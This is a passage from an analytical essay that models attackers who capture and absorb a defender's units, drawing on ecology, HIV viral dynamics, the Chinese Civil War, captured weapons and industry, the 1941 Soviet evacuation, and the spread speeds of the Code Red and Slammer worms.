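These figures overstate the defender's ability to rebuild, because the equations allow a base to regrow from a handful of units and few industries could do that. A country that has lost its power stations, for example, may be unable to rebuild anything else.

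### The critical base size

Now let $c$ exceed $x$. Attackers still need to take units fast enough to replace those of their own that drop out. They can invade an undamaged base only if

$$K > \frac{m}{a(c - x)}.$$

With $a = 0.001$, $c = 0.5$, $x = 0.3$ and $m = 0.1$, and rates measured per day, the critical size is 500. A small group of attackers shrinks by 2% a day in a base of 400, but grows by 10% a day in a base of 1,000, doubling in about a week.

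The reproduction number in an undamaged base is $caK/(m + xaK)$, which is 0.91 for the base of 400 and 1.25 for the base of 1,000. As $K$ increases, it approaches $c/x$, here 1.67, which is its value when attackers are lost only in contact fighting. Other attacker losses protect a small base, but this protection weakens as the base grows.

With $r = 0.05$, the base of 1,000 eventually settles at 500 defended units and 25 attackers. If the model starts with one attacker and ignores chance, the number of attackers first peaks at about 49 after eight weeks, and the base drops to about 370 roughly three weeks later before recovering to 500.

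The defended base ends up at the critical size, and the formula for that size contains neither $r$ nor $K$. Attackers multiply when the base is above 500 and decline when it is below, so any extra output lasts only until there are enough attackers to consume it.

| Change to the example | Defended units | Attackers | Units lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($K = 1{,}000$, $r = 0.05$) | 500 | 25 | 12.5 |
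| Rebuild twice as fast | 500 | 50 | 25 |
| Double the size of the undamaged base | 500 | 37.5 | 18.75 |
| Raise $x$ from 0.3 to 0.35 | 667 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Raise $x$ from 0.3 to 0.4 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Double $m$ | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

A defender who kept the base at 490 units would have nearly as many units as one who built 1,000, and would face no attackers. A defender can safely keep 900 units in two isolated bases of 450, but not in a single base.

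All this assumes contact fighting. Under aimed fire, a small intrusion fails no matter how much the base produces. The result also assumes that every new unit is as exposed as the old ones.

### The paradox of enrichment

In *Paradox of enrichment* (1971), the ecologist Rosenzweig examined six models of a species that lives off another, and in each of them, giving the prey more nutrients or energy tended to destroy the steady state. He warned that trying to increase an ecosystem's food yield could decimate the species people wanted more of.

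The equations above don't behave this way. After a disturbance they always return to the same steady state, though more slowly when $K$ is large. The instability appears once attackers need time to deal with each unit. If every capture occupies an attacker for a time $h$, the attack term becomes $aAD/(1 + ahD)$, and one attacker can never take more than $1/h$ units a day. The break-even size of the base is then

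$$D^* = \frac{m}{a(c - x - mh)},$$

and the steady state gives way to permanent cycles when

$$K > 2D^* + \frac{1}{ah}.$$

If each capture takes a day, attackers die out in a base below 1,000 and reach a steady state in one between 1,000 and 3,000. Above 3,000, attackers busy with captures can't hold back a recovering base, so it grows well past break-even. The attackers then multiply, overshoot and crash it. *The stability of ecosystems* (Roy and Chattopadhyay, 2007) describes how these cycles widen as $K$ rises, bringing the prey, the predators or both closer to zero. At the bottom of such a cycle, bad luck could wipe out either the defended base or the attackers.

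A few laboratory experiments show the effect. In 1979 Veilleux kept *Didinium*, a single-celled predator, with *Paramecium*, its prey, and varied the nutrients for the bacteria that *Paramecium* eats. The two species coexisted at steady numbers when nutrient concentrations were low, oscillated when they were intermediate, and could not coexist when they were high. But most experiments in Roy and Chattopadhyay's review did not show the effect. McCauley and Murdoch grew water fleas and algae in nutrient-rich and nutrient-poor tanks in 1990 and found cycles of similar size in both.

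The review also contains evidence against the simpler claim that prey gain nothing from enrichment. Algae settle at higher densities in lakes with more phosphorus, whereas under the equations above their density would stay the same. One explanation is that grazers can't eat some of the algae, which take up the extra nutrients. Another is that predators die faster when they are crowded. In that case $m$ rises with $A$, the break-even size rises with $m$, and the defender keeps part of any extra output.

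The most relevant case for a defender is prey that can hide. In a model by Abrams and Walters, prey move between a refuge and the open. Enrichment mostly increases the number of prey in the refuge, and predators eat only those that come out, which keeps the system stable. Experiments by Persson and colleagues in 2001 support this: enrichment destabilized the vulnerable prey but had little effect on the invulnerable ones. So whether extra output feeds an attacker depends heavily on where the defender puts it.

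### Armies with a home base

Military supply usually does come from somewhere the enemy's soldiers can't reach. Bellany (1999), in *Modelling War*, borrowed the idea of carrying capacity from ecology and gave each side a ceiling, the largest force its economy, population and allies can support in the field. Fresh troops arrive in proportion to the gap between that ceiling and the present force. With aimed fire,

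$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \rho_D(K_D - D) - aA, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = \rho_A(K_A - A) - bD,$$

where $K_D$ and $K_A$ are the ceilings and $\rho_D$ and $\rho_A$ are the resupply rates.

In Lanchester's original version, any advantage under aimed fire grows until one side is gone. In this version, the side that loses men faster also has a wider gap to fill, so it receives more replacements. This produces a stable stalemate if $ab < \rho_D\rho_A$ and neither ceiling is too far below the other. Bellany regards this as the normal state of modern war and thinks it explains why the major wars of the twentieth century lasted longer than at least one side expected.

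For the Western Front in the First World War, Bellany estimated that each soldier put 0.32 enemy soldiers permanently out of action per year and that resupply closed 45% of the gap between an army's size and its ceiling per year. The ratio of these rates is 0.71, and a stalemate between equal sides requires a ratio below 1. At these rates, two equal armies settle at 58% of their ceilings. If one side raises its ceiling by 100,000 men, its field army grows by about 200,000 and the enemy's shrinks by about 140,000, because the extra soldiers reduce the enemy's army, which then inflicts fewer losses. Extra supply therefore has the opposite effect here to the one it has on a base of 1,000 in the capture model.

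Bellany's equations don't include capture. If we add a gain of $caA$ to the attackers and keep the same rates and equal ceilings, the stalemate becomes impossible once $c$ exceeds about 0.41, because the defender can't replace units fast enough to keep up with an attacker that captures them.

With Bellany's First World War figures, the stalemate in the model ends once one side's ceiling drops below 71% of the enemy's, and that side loses. A stable front lets a commander divert forces to attack the enemy's supply lines and economy with little risk, and a modest success there can be enough to win the war. Bellany's examples are the Gulf War of 1990–91 and the Kosovo war of 1999, in which air attacks made the ground battle a formality or unnecessary.

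The evidence for the model is thin. It rests on John Voevodsky's finding that forces in five wars grew quickly at first and then levelled off. An army growing towards a maximum size would follow that curve even if it took no losses. *War Duration*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, adds that Voevodsky found the pattern for each side separately, while Bellany derived it only for the two sides together, and only by assuming that both had the same kill and resupply rates. The First World War estimate depends on the same assumption and a rough figure for the French army's initial strength.

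A force can also outgrow what its supporters will tolerate. Zuparic, Shelyag and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling host population support for combat adversaries*, model civilians who withdraw support from an army that becomes too large. In one example, two armies are equally lethal and Blue starts with twice as many troops as Red. Blue loses when the civilians' tolerance for either side is low, and wins when that tolerance is twice as high. Zuparic and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data from a real war.

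### HIV and the cells it feeds on

Researchers have measured the rates needed to test these ideas in HIV. The virus multiplies in CD4 T cells, or helper cells, which organise much of the immune response. The body responds to infection by activating and multiplying helper cells, and HIV infects activated cells far more easily than resting ones. A stronger response can therefore give the virus more cells to multiply in.

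Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2018), in *Insight into treatment of HIV infection from viral dynamics models*, set out the basic model, with $T$ uninfected target cells, $I$ infected cells and $V$ free virus particles:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \lambda - dT - \beta TV, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta TV - \delta I, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = kI - uV.$$

The body supplies new cells at a constant rate $\lambda$, and uninfected cells die at rate $d$. The virus infects cells at a rate set by $\beta$. Infected cells each release $k$ virus particles a day and die at rate $\delta$, and the body clears free virus at rate $u$. If $T$ is the number of uninfected cells, the supply term $\lambda - dT$ has the same form as Bellany's resupply, with a ceiling of $\lambda/d$ cells, but here the virus multiplies inside the cells that the body supplies.

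Counted in infected cells, the reproduction number of the virus is

$$R_0 = \frac{\lambda\beta k}{d\delta u}.$$

If $R_0$ exceeds 1, uninfected cells settle at $\delta u/(\beta k)$, which doesn't depend on the supply rate $\lambda$. In Hill and colleagues' worked example, $R_0$ is 3 and the body starts with 1,000 target cells per microlitre of blood and ends up with 333 uninfected cells and 67 infected ones. Doubling the supply of new cells leaves uninfected cells at 333 and raises infected cells to 167. The virus infects all the extra cells, just as the attackers took all the extra production in the base of 1,000.

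Researchers learned how fast this happens by giving patients drugs that block new infections. The amount of virus in the blood began to fall almost at once. Free virus lasts only about an hour, so the rate of decline reflected the lifespan of infected cells, which is about a day. By the model's estimate, around a billion infected cells die each day across the whole body. New infections nearly balanced these rapid deaths during the years without symptoms, when the infection had appeared dormant.

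At the start of an infection, the virus doubles in about 16 hours. Estimates of $R_0$ range from 2 to 25, with a median of about 8. To push it below 1, drugs have to block at least 88% of new infections at the median and 96% at the top of the range.

This simple model roughly reproduces the course of early infection, including a peak followed by a decline, but it can't explain AIDS. The virus infects only about one in a thousand CD4 cells at any time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it depletes them simply by infecting and killing them. Hill and colleagues note that modeling in more detail how the body replaces its cells improves the fit to CD4 counts but still doesn't account for the full progression to AIDS.

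### Losing the cells that recognise the virus

It matters which cells the virus infects as well as how many. In 2002 Daniel Douek and colleagues reported that HIV preferentially infects the helper cells that recognise it. When patients interrupted treatment, viral DNA increased more in those cells than in helper cells that recognise other infections. A likely reason is that cells responding to a virus gather where the virus is. NIAID's *HIV Selectively Suppresses Anti-HIV Defense Cells* reports that Douek concluded a vaccine should also raise antibodies and killer T cells. Killer T cells destroy infected cells and are not themselves infected by HIV.

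Brenchley, Ruff and colleagues (2006), in *Preferential Infection Shortens the Life Span*, compared helper cells that respond to HIV with those that respond to cytomegalovirus, a common and usually harmless virus, in 23 people who carried both. Far fewer cells responded to HIV, even though the body contained more HIV than cytomegalovirus, and those cells rarely matured. The researchers concluded that infection was killing them early.

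Two of the 23 were exceptions. They had many mature helper cells against HIV, and the virus did not infect those cells more often than others. Some of the cells also recognised cytomegalovirus, which had apparently driven them to maturity. Yet neither person controlled HIV, and one developed AIDS. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that protecting whatever organises a defence is not enough by itself.

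### Tipping the outcome with early treatment

In 1999 Dominik Wodarz and Martin Nowak worked out what could follow when an attacker removes the cells that a lasting defence depends on. Their model, which CellML's *Wodarz, Nowak, 1999* summarises, tracks uninfected and infected helper cells, killer cells, and the precursors that turn into killer cells. With $D$ for uninfected helpers, $A$ for infected ones and $W$ for precursors, the equation for precursors in CellML's *Specific therapy regimes could lead to long-term immunological control of HIV* becomes

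$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \gamma AW(D - q) - \omega W,$$

where $\gamma$, $q$ and $\omega$ are constants. Precursors need infected cells to stimulate them and uninfected helpers to support them. If the number of helpers falls below $q$, precursors turn into killer cells faster than they can multiply, and the supply runs out.

The same person can therefore settle into either of two lasting conditions. In one, the virus keeps helpers scarce, precursors disappear, and nothing brings the virus down. In the other, killer cells keep the virus low, so helpers stay plentiful and maintain the precursors. Early drug treatment can preserve enough helpers for the body to reach the second condition and stay there after treatment ends. For people with a long-standing infection, Wodarz and Nowak suggested planned breaks from treatment or boosts to the immune system. The breaks call for caution because HIV-specific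 helpers are especially vulnerable when treatment stops.

HIV treatment leaves behind a reservoir of resting cells with dormant virus in their DNA that can restart the infection years later. *Post-treatment control of HIV infection* (2015) adds this reservoir to a model of the killer-cell response. When the response is weak, the virus always returns, and when the response is strong enough, the body always controls the virus. In between, the outcome depends on how large the reservoir is when treatment stops, which would be another reason to treat early.

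A recent trial allows a partial check. *Broadly neutralizing antibodies in adult males living with HIV* (Fumagalli, Kaczynska and colleagues, 2026) reports on 68 men who had started treatment soon after infection and then stopped. Half received long-acting antibodies that block many strains of HIV, and the rest received a placebo. Within 20 weeks, the virus had rebounded in 8 of the 34 men who got antibodies and 30 of the 34 who got the placebo. At 96 weeks, 7 of 29 in the antibody group were still off treatment, compared with 2 of 32 in the placebo group.

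Early treatment alone thus rarely produced lasting control in this trial. Reservoir size also didn't predict how soon people had to restart treatment, contrary to what the 2015 model would suggest, but this is a weak test because all the men had been treated early and had small reservoirs. The virus tended to rebound later in men whose reservoir viruses were more sensitive to antibodies, including the men's own.

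Smaller studies suggest that a strong immune response helps control the virus. In *Correlates of HIV-1 control after combination immunotherapy* (2025), ten people received a vaccine, an immune stimulant and antibodies before stopping treatment, and seven showed some control of the virus regardless of their remaining antibody levels. Those whose killer cells multiplied strongly when the virus first returned had less virus later. The study had no control group. *Autologous neutralizing antibodies and polyfunctional T cells* (2026) describes three people who controlled the virus without drugs after receiving antibodies, one for more than 6.5 years so far and another for more than 7.5. All three still carried infectious virus in their reservoirs, and all had strong helper- and killer-cell responses before they stopped treatment. The third person's virus returned after two and a half years with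 mutations that let it escape both antibodies and T cells.

So control can outlast the treatment that produced it, as Wodarz and Nowak's model predicts. The trials show less clearly why this happens, and the control may not be permanent.

### High virus loads without disease

Sooty mangabeys, West African monkeys that carry SIV, a relative of HIV, complicate the idea that such a virus wins by consuming its host's cells. They often have as much virus in their blood as people with untreated HIV, yet they rarely develop AIDS. Their immune systems react strongly at first but calm down within weeks, while in people immune activation persists for years.

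In people, more virus goes with faster loss of CD4 cells. *The Hitchhiker Guide to CD4+ T-Cell Depletion in Lentiviral Infection* reports an annual decline in these cells of 15.9% for untreated HIV-1 and 4.1% for HIV-2, which replicates much less. This link does not hold in mangabeys. One proposed explanation is that the virus mostly infects short-lived cells and spares the long-lived memory cells that replace them. In the regrowth model, this corresponds to an attacker that takes much of the output but leaves the means of production alone. A defender can survive this for a long time, even though the number of attackers stays high.

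### Where the comparison with organised defenders fails

HIV infects helper T cells, which organise the immune response, so the body can't call for more help without producing more cells that HIV can infect. An army or a company can respond with things the attacker can't use. The body does this too when it sends killer T cells, but these still depend on helper T cells.

A cell infected with HIV dies within a day or so, so the virus has to replace nearly its whole active population that often. A captured tank or computer may work for years, in which case its $m$ is far smaller. Since the critical base size is proportional to $m$, an attacker that captures such durable equipment can sustain itself with a much smaller base.

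The exchange ratio may also be the wrong way to describe killer cells. In *CD8+ Lymphocytes Control Viral Replication in SIVmac239-Infected Rhesus Macaques*, researchers removed these cells from infected monkeys and found no measurable increase in how long infected cells lived. Killer cells therefore probably don't hold the virus back mainly by killing infected cells, at least in animals with a lot of virus. They may instead suppress the virus inside living cells, which would be closer to lowering the attack rate than to raising $x$.

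Finally, an organised defender can choose where to rebuild. A country at war can move its factories beyond the enemy's reach, but the body has to keep making helper cells where the virus can infect them.

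## Have armies won by absorbing captured soldiers, weapons and factories?

Captured soldiers and weapons have helped armies win, but the largest modern case, the Chinese Civil War of 1946–49, is not evidence that capture can win a war by itself. In the first two years, the Communist army enlisted about three prisoners for every ten soldiers the Nationalists lost. These prisoners were just enough to replace its own losses, and its growth came from peasant recruits. Captured weapons can be useful within days if the army that takes them has the crews, parts and ammunition. A conqueror can also extract a great deal from an occupied industrial economy, unless the defender moves or wrecks the factories first.

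In the equations, the attacker is the side that captures units and the defended base is the side that loses them, regardless of who started the war.

### Prisoners in the Chinese Civil War

In July 1946 China's Nationalist government had 4.3 million men under arms and the Communists had 1.2 million. *On the September Meeting* (Mao, 1948), a circular to Communist Party members, gives the Party's own figures for the next two years. The Nationalists lost 2.64 million men in the fighting, including 1.63 million captured, and about 450,000 more deserted. The Communists enlisted about 800,000 of their prisoners and 1.6 million peasants who had received land, and their army grew to 2.8 million.

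So 62% of the soldiers lost in the fighting became prisoners, and 49% of the prisoners joined the Communist army:

$$c \approx 0.62 \times 0.49 \approx 0.30.$$

The same accounts give a rough exchange ratio. The original 1.2 million men, the prisoners and the peasants add up to 3.6 million. Since the Communist army had only 2.8 million men in June 1948, about 800,000 must have died, deserted or otherwise left. That is 0.30 Communists lost for each Nationalist lost, so $x$ and $c$ were about equal. Defenders need $x$ above $c$ to win in contact fighting, so the Nationalists were at the threshold even without counting the Communists' peasant recruits.

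Mao had reasons to exaggerate Nationalist losses. If the true losses were smaller, $x$ and $c$ would both be larger but still equal. The comparison depends instead on how many prisoners were enlisted and on the assumption that few people joined in other ways.

The Nationalists recruited 2.44 million men over the same two years, enough to replace about four-fifths of their losses, including desertions. For every three men they recruited, one Nationalist soldier ended up in the Communist army.

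Over the next three years, the Communists planned to enlist 1.7 million prisoners, 60% of those they expected to take, along with 2 million peasants. They expected the Nationalists to lose 4.5 million men, so the planned capture fraction was 0.38 (1.7 million out of 4.5 million). Even if the plan succeeded, the Nationalists would still have about 2 million men in mid-1951.

The war went much faster. In November 1948, Mao put Nationalist losses over the previous four months at a million, nearly twice the earlier monthly rate (*Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*). The Nationalists were down to about 2.9 million men, and the Communists had more than 3 million. Less than a year later, Mao proclaimed the People's Republic.

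Much of the Communist army that won the Chinese Civil War came from the Nationalist side. Former Nationalist prisoners made up about half of its 5.2 million troops in May 1950, according to Ma (2021), *“解放战士”为人民而献身*, a Shanghai newspaper article about these "liberated soldiers". Common Program, a website on the period, also describes former Nationalists as a significant part of the army, particularly in two of its four field armies, the Third and the Fourth.

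The official total of Nationalist losses for the whole war is about 8 million. With that total, Ma's figure implies a $c$ of about 0.3, counting only the men still serving in 1950. The true $c$ would be higher, because some enlisted prisoners had died or left by then.

### Turning prisoners into soldiers

In August 1947, according to Ma, the Communist Party aimed to enlist 80–90% of captured soldiers and a few junior officers. The two-year average was only about half, partly because the army sent home the old, the weak and the disabled, and partly because it gave prisoners a choice. Alpha History, a history website, says they were offered either the fare home or a place in the army, though the fighting kept some men from reaching home.

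Captured soldiers who enlisted did not always fight for their new army. In one company in the north-east, they were deserting or firing into the air during battles. Political officers had them tell one another how landlords had treated them and how they had gone hungry. The officers wanted to persuade each man that his poverty came from oppression rather than bad luck, and that he was now fighting for himself.

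From the autumn of 1947, the whole Communist army held "speaking bitterness" sessions, together with "three check-ups" on each soldier's class background, work and will to fight. In a March 1948 commentary, Mao presented this as a new kind of ideological education for the army. *Speaking bitterness* (Wu, 2014) describes a less spontaneous process, in which the Party organised and controlled the sessions because it faced widespread passive resistance and scepticism.

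Former Nationalist soldiers also had material reasons to stay. Under the land law of September 1947, a former Nationalist who joined counted as a revolutionary soldier, and his family got the same share of land as other peasants. Ma also describes companies in which soldiers looked after the accounts, criticised their officers and could join the Party. One prisoner recalled that soldiers in the Nationalist army hadn't dared to ask about the money.

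Captured soldiers could change sides quickly. The Communists captured Xu Huizi in November 1948, and he fought for them in the next campaign, which began later that month. He became a full general in 1994. Ma selected success stories like this one, so Xu's case doesn't show how long the change usually took.

Prisoners also brought skills that peasants didn't have. Captured men made up nearly all of the Third Field Army's howitzer regiment and of the army's first anti-aircraft artillery. One wartime photograph shows former prisoners driving captured tanks past a crowd of Nationalist soldiers waiting to be processed.

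Sometimes whole units changed sides. *China Culture Daily* (2010) counts 1.88 million Nationalist troops who came over by revolt, surrender or agreed reorganisation, with more than 1,500 generals, 97 ships and 128 aircraft. It claims that one political instructor was enough to remake a company of about a hundred men, and a few hundred officials were enough for an army of tens of thousands. Nearly every man in such a unit joins the other side, so $c$ is close to 1, but the unit may keep its old officers and loyalties.

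### How loyal were they?

The Korean War is an unusual test because many of the Chinese soldiers who fought there were former Nationalists, and United Nations forces took about 21,000 Chinese prisoners. David Cheng Chang's *The Hijacked War* puts former Nationalists at more than 60–70% of the Chinese force. After a long dispute over whether prisoners had to go home, about 14,300 went to Nationalist Taiwan and about 7,100 returned to China.

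*To Return Home or “Return to Taiwan”*, an earlier dissertation by Chang (2011), shows that past service in the Nationalist army explains very little about which prisoners chose Taiwan. Of those who went to Taiwan, 66.7% had served in that army, compared with 59.3% of a sample of 3,200 prisoners who wanted to return to China.

If that sample was typical, about 69% of the former Nationalists went to Taiwan, compared with 62% of the other prisoners. Many prisoners did not choose freely, because a core of anti-Communist prisoners controlled most of the others by persuasion, coercion and occasionally torture or murder. The figures therefore can't show what each man would have done if left alone. But the figures do suggest that an attacker can lose absorbed soldiers when the enemy captures them, and that it can lose its other recruits almost as easily.

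### Did capture cause the victory?

If the Communists had enlisted no prisoners before June 1948 and everything else had gone the same way, they would have had 2 million men instead of 2.8 million. That is still far more than they started with, but it is 55% of the Nationalist strength at the time instead of 77%. The Communists enlisted twice as many peasants as prisoners.

Recruiting peasants was getting harder, however. By February 1947, some Communist areas were short of labour for farming. Later that year, Mao reported that the army in the north-west had fought for more than five months without any village recruits, replacing its losses entirely with prisoners. In July 1948 the Party ordered that all new soldiers for the front come from prisoners and from local units promoted to the main army.

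In *论老解放区的参军动员*, a study of one county in Shandong, Wang (2005) argues that land reform didn't fill the ranks by itself either, and that peasants joined because the Party's village organisations mobilised them. Some officials complained that recruitment became harder after land reform because peasants wanted to stay home and enjoy what they had gained. In another village, a former headman put plasters on his face and pretended to be ill when it was his turn to carry stretchers.

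An army usually has to win a battle before it can take prisoners in large numbers, so capture must have been a result of success at least as much as a cause. But capture also made further success easier. Alpha History reports that after the Communists took the city of Jinzhou in October 1948, more and more Nationalist soldiers let themselves be captured. A soldier who expects land or his fare home has less reason to keep fighting, so good treatment of prisoners can lower $x$ while raising $c$.

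This evidence suggests that prisoners kept the Communist army going in the first two years and probably shortened the war after that. It's harder to argue that the Communists would have lost without them. The figures to mid-1948 show that the army was already growing on its own recruits, and the Nationalist collapse that followed was much faster than the Party's plan for absorbing prisoners.

### When people join the winning side

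The surrenders after Jinzhou suggest that $c$ can rise as the attacker looks more likely to win. Atkinson and colleagues model a similar effect among civilians. In the basic version of their model of revolts, loyalties never change and the starting sizes of the forces don't affect who wins. In another version, people shift their support towards the side that controls more of the population. If $u$ is the share of the population that supports the government and $v$ is the share it controls, their equation for support simplifies to

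$$\frac{du}{dt} = \alpha(v - u),$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which people switch. Support catches up with control. Since each side fights better among its own supporters, a change in support then leads to a further change in control.

Suppose the population's loyalties are evenly split, and each side takes ground among its own supporters twice as fast as the enemy does among them. If loyalties are fixed, each side ends up controlling half the population, and a government that suffers a setback eventually recovers the lost ground. If loyalties can shift, the even split is a tipping point. A government that loses a little ground then loses supporters, fights less well as a result, and eventually loses everything, though this takes longer if people switch sides more slowly.

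When the sides aren't equally effective, the tipping point moves. Let $r_G$ be the government's advantage over the rebels among government supporters, and $r_R$ the rebels' advantage over the government among rebel supporters. The balance is at

$$u = v = \frac{1 + r_R}{2 + r_G + r_R}.$$

If the rebels have a fourfold advantage on their own ground and the government has only a twofold advantage on its own, the balance point is 62.5%. A government that has the support of 55% of the population and controls the same share will then probably lose.

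An early defeat therefore matters much more if people follow the winner. The defender may have to prevent the first losses even if that requires heavy sacrifices, because those losses determine which side everyone else joins. If loyalties were fixed, the defender could give ground and recover later.

Atkinson and colleagues applied the fixed version to Afghanistan in 2011. They assumed that the Taliban had the support of 54% of the population, based on the share of the country where it had a permanent presence. The stalemate would then continue as long as the government's advantage among its own supporters stayed above 1.17 and the Taliban's advantage among its supporters stayed above 0.85. The government could avoid defeat by looking after the areas it already held.

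It lasted another ten years. As American forces withdrew, the Taliban took its first provincial capital on August 6, 2021, and entered Kabul on August 15. It often advanced without a fight, which looks more like the version with shifting loyalties. But the withdrawal also changed how well each side could fight, so the fixed version could explain the defeat too, though it explains the speed less easily.

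People don't always side with whoever is winning. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) describes rebels who recruit among civilians harmed by government fire. Recruitment may stay low until the damage passes a threshold and then rise sharply. It may also fall again when the damage is so great that communities turn against the rebels or have no one left to send. Under some conditions in the model, a government loses the war because it increases its firepower.

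### Captured weapons

Soldiers who change sides often bring weapons. By Mao's count, the Chinese Communists captured nearly 900,000 rifles, 64,000 machine-guns and 14,100 artillery pieces, including 1,100 heavy guns, in the two years to June 1948. The rifles amounted to about one for every three soldiers the Nationalists lost, and slightly more than one for each prisoner the Communists enlisted. The Communists badly needed these weapons because their own war industries were inadequate and could hardly make steel.

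Captured rifles are easy to reuse, but more complicated weapons need people and supplies that the new owner may not have. When the Afghan army collapsed in 2021, it held American-funded equipment that the US Defense Department later valued at about $7.1 billion, including more than 40,000 vehicles and 300,000 weapons. The Taliban could use the rifles and trucks immediately.

The Taliban had difficulty taking over the Afghan air force's aircraft. Afghan pilots had flown dozens of them to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, and American troops disabled 78 more at Kabul airport before leaving. The foreign contractors the air force had depended on for maintenance had also left. The Taliban got some helicopters flying again, but in September 2022 a captured Black Hawk crashed on a training flight in Kabul, killing three people.

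An attacker can also find simpler uses for a complicated weapon. The Iraqi prime minister Haider al-Abadi said in 2015 that Iraq had lost 2,300 Humvees (American military vehicles) when Islamic State took Mosul in June 2014. Islamic State drove some of them normally and filled others with explosives to use as bombs. An armoured vehicle used as a bomb needs only enough fuel and repair for one short trip, and its $c$ is high on the day of capture and zero soon afterwards.

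Ukraine could make good use of captured Russian tanks because both armies used Soviet designs. Ukrainian crews already knew how to operate many of the models, and mechanics could strip damaged tanks for parts. In October 2022 the British defence ministry estimated that Ukraine had captured at least 440 Russian tanks, and that captured vehicles might make up more than half of its tanks in the field.

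Oryx, a group that counts losses from photographs, had recorded about 1,700 lost Russian tanks by February 2023, around 540 of them captured. This gives a $c$ of about 0.32, but some of the captured tanks were beyond repair. The true share captured may also be lower, since Ukrainians could most easily photograph tanks on ground they held.

Most of those captures came in 2022, when Russian troops hurriedly retreated from around Kyiv and Kharkiv. Over the next two years, Oryx's count of lost Russian tanks more than doubled, while its count of captured ones barely rose. So $c$ depends on how a unit is lost as well as on its type, because an army that retreats in disorder leaves working tanks behind, while one that holds its ground loses them mostly to enemy fire.

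### Does conquering an industrial economy pay?

A captured factory could keep making replacements for captured tanks that break down. Political scientists disagree about how much a conqueror can gain from one. Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless conqueror can profit from a modern industrial society because it has a large surplus to take. Its railways, banks and civil service also make it easier to tax and police, and most people will cooperate rather than starve or be shot.

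Germany took a large share of occupied France's output during the Second World War. After the armistice of 1940, it charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost, and the payments began within a few months of the French defeat. Germany also set an exchange rate that made French goods cheap for Germans. The economic historians Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White estimated that payments reached more than half of French output in 1943. Output had fallen by about 40% by then, so the payments equaled about a third of France's annual output before the war.

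Stephen Brooks replied in *Producing Security* (2005) that firms now make advanced goods in stages spread over many countries, so a conqueror who takes one country gets only some of the stages. A factory that assembles aircraft is of little use if the engines come from a country that has stopped selling them. Advanced industries also depend on skilled people who can leave or do poor work, and on foreign investment that an invasion would scare off.

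Liberman has the better evidence, but it comes mostly from the first half of the twentieth century. Brooks's argument is plausible for the industries he discusses, but no recent conquest of a rich economy has tested it. It applies less to farms, mines and power stations, which an occupier can run with fewer supplies from abroad. It would also be weaker if the conqueror already controlled the countries that make the imported parts.

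### The Soviet evacuation of 1941

The Soviet Union tried to leave Germany as little as possible to exploit. By the official count, it moved 1,523 industrial plants east between July and November 1941, including 1,360 large ones. Most went to the Urals, Siberia, Central Asia and the Volga region. The move took about 1.5 million wagonloads on railways that were also carrying troops west.

Engineers destroyed much of what they couldn't move. They flooded coal mines in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, and on 18 August Soviet troops blew up the dam on the Dnieper. The flood killed soldiers and civilians downstream, though historians disagree about how many.

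Soviet industrial output in November 1941 was less than half of what it had been in June. This was partly because the Germans had taken the area that had produced around 60% of Soviet coal and steel, and partly because factories could not produce anything while they were being evacuated. But the Soviet planning chief Nikolai Voznesensky later wrote that by March 1942 the eastern regions alone were making as many arms as the whole country had at the start of the war.

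Germany got little from the industry left behind, and the Donbas mines never produced more than a small fraction of their pre-war output under occupation. $c$ was zero for plants evacuated in time and close to zero for demolished plants and flooded mines, but the defender lost the evacuated plants for only months and the others for years.

By contrast, Germany captured most French factories intact. France surrendered after six weeks, so it had little time to move anything. Nowhere on the French mainland was beyond German reach, whereas the Soviet Union had thousands of kilometres to retreat into.

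Several of the estimates below are near 0.3. This is a coincidence, because they measure different things and each is based on a single war.

| Captured asset | Estimated $c$ | Delay before it was useful |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, China, 1946–48 | 0.3 per soldier lost | As little as a few weeks |
| Rifles, China, 1946–48 | 0.3 per soldier lost | Almost none |
| Tanks, Ukraine, to February 2023 | At most about 0.3 per tank lost | Days if intact, longer if damaged |
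| Aircraft at Kabul airport, 2021 | Near 0 at first | Months or more |
| French economy, 1943 | About 0.3 of pre-war output per year | A few months |
| Evacuated Soviet plants, 1941 | 0 | Never useful to Germany |

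## How quickly must defenders respond?

Defenders have to start resisting while the attackers are still few enough to beat. In the example below, even a small intrusion passes that point after about twelve doublings if nobody resists. At the speed of Code Red, a worm that spread among web servers in 2001, twelve doublings take most of a working day, which is long enough for a well-organised team to act. At the speed of Slammer, which infected database servers in 2003, they take less than two minutes, so only an automatic defence can act in time.

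### Counting in doublings

Suppose that every lost unit joins the attackers ($c = 1$) and that the defenders don't resist at first. The equations for contact fighting become

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -aAD, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = aAD.$$

The total $A + D$ never changes, so the number of attackers per defended unit grows at a constant rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{A}{D} = aD + aA = a(A_0 + D_0).$$

While attackers are few, this ratio doubles as fast as their number does. Later, their growth slows because targets run short, but the ratio keeps doubling at the same pace because its denominator is shrinking.

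A defence that fights at exchange ratio $x$ can win only if there are fewer than $x - 1$ attackers per defended unit when it begins. The ratio starts at $A_0/D_0$ and reaches $x - 1$ after $n$ doublings, where

$$n = \log_2\frac{(x - 1)D_0}{A_0}.$$

With 100,000 computers, 10 attackers and $x = 1.5$, the limit is $\log_2 5{,}000$, or 12.3 doublings. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red, so the limit is about 7.6 hours. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same group, gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds for Slammer, so the limit is 104 seconds.

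A defence that starts exactly at the limit saves no computers, because the attackers already hold a third of them and beating the attackers uses up the rest. Starting one doubling earlier saves about 40,000 computers, two doublings earlier 67,000, and three doublings earlier 82,000.

Defenders also need time to notice the attack. If they notice it when 1,000 computers are infected, 6.6 of the 12.3 doublings have already happened. That leaves them 3.5 hours at Code Red's pace and 48 seconds at Slammer's.

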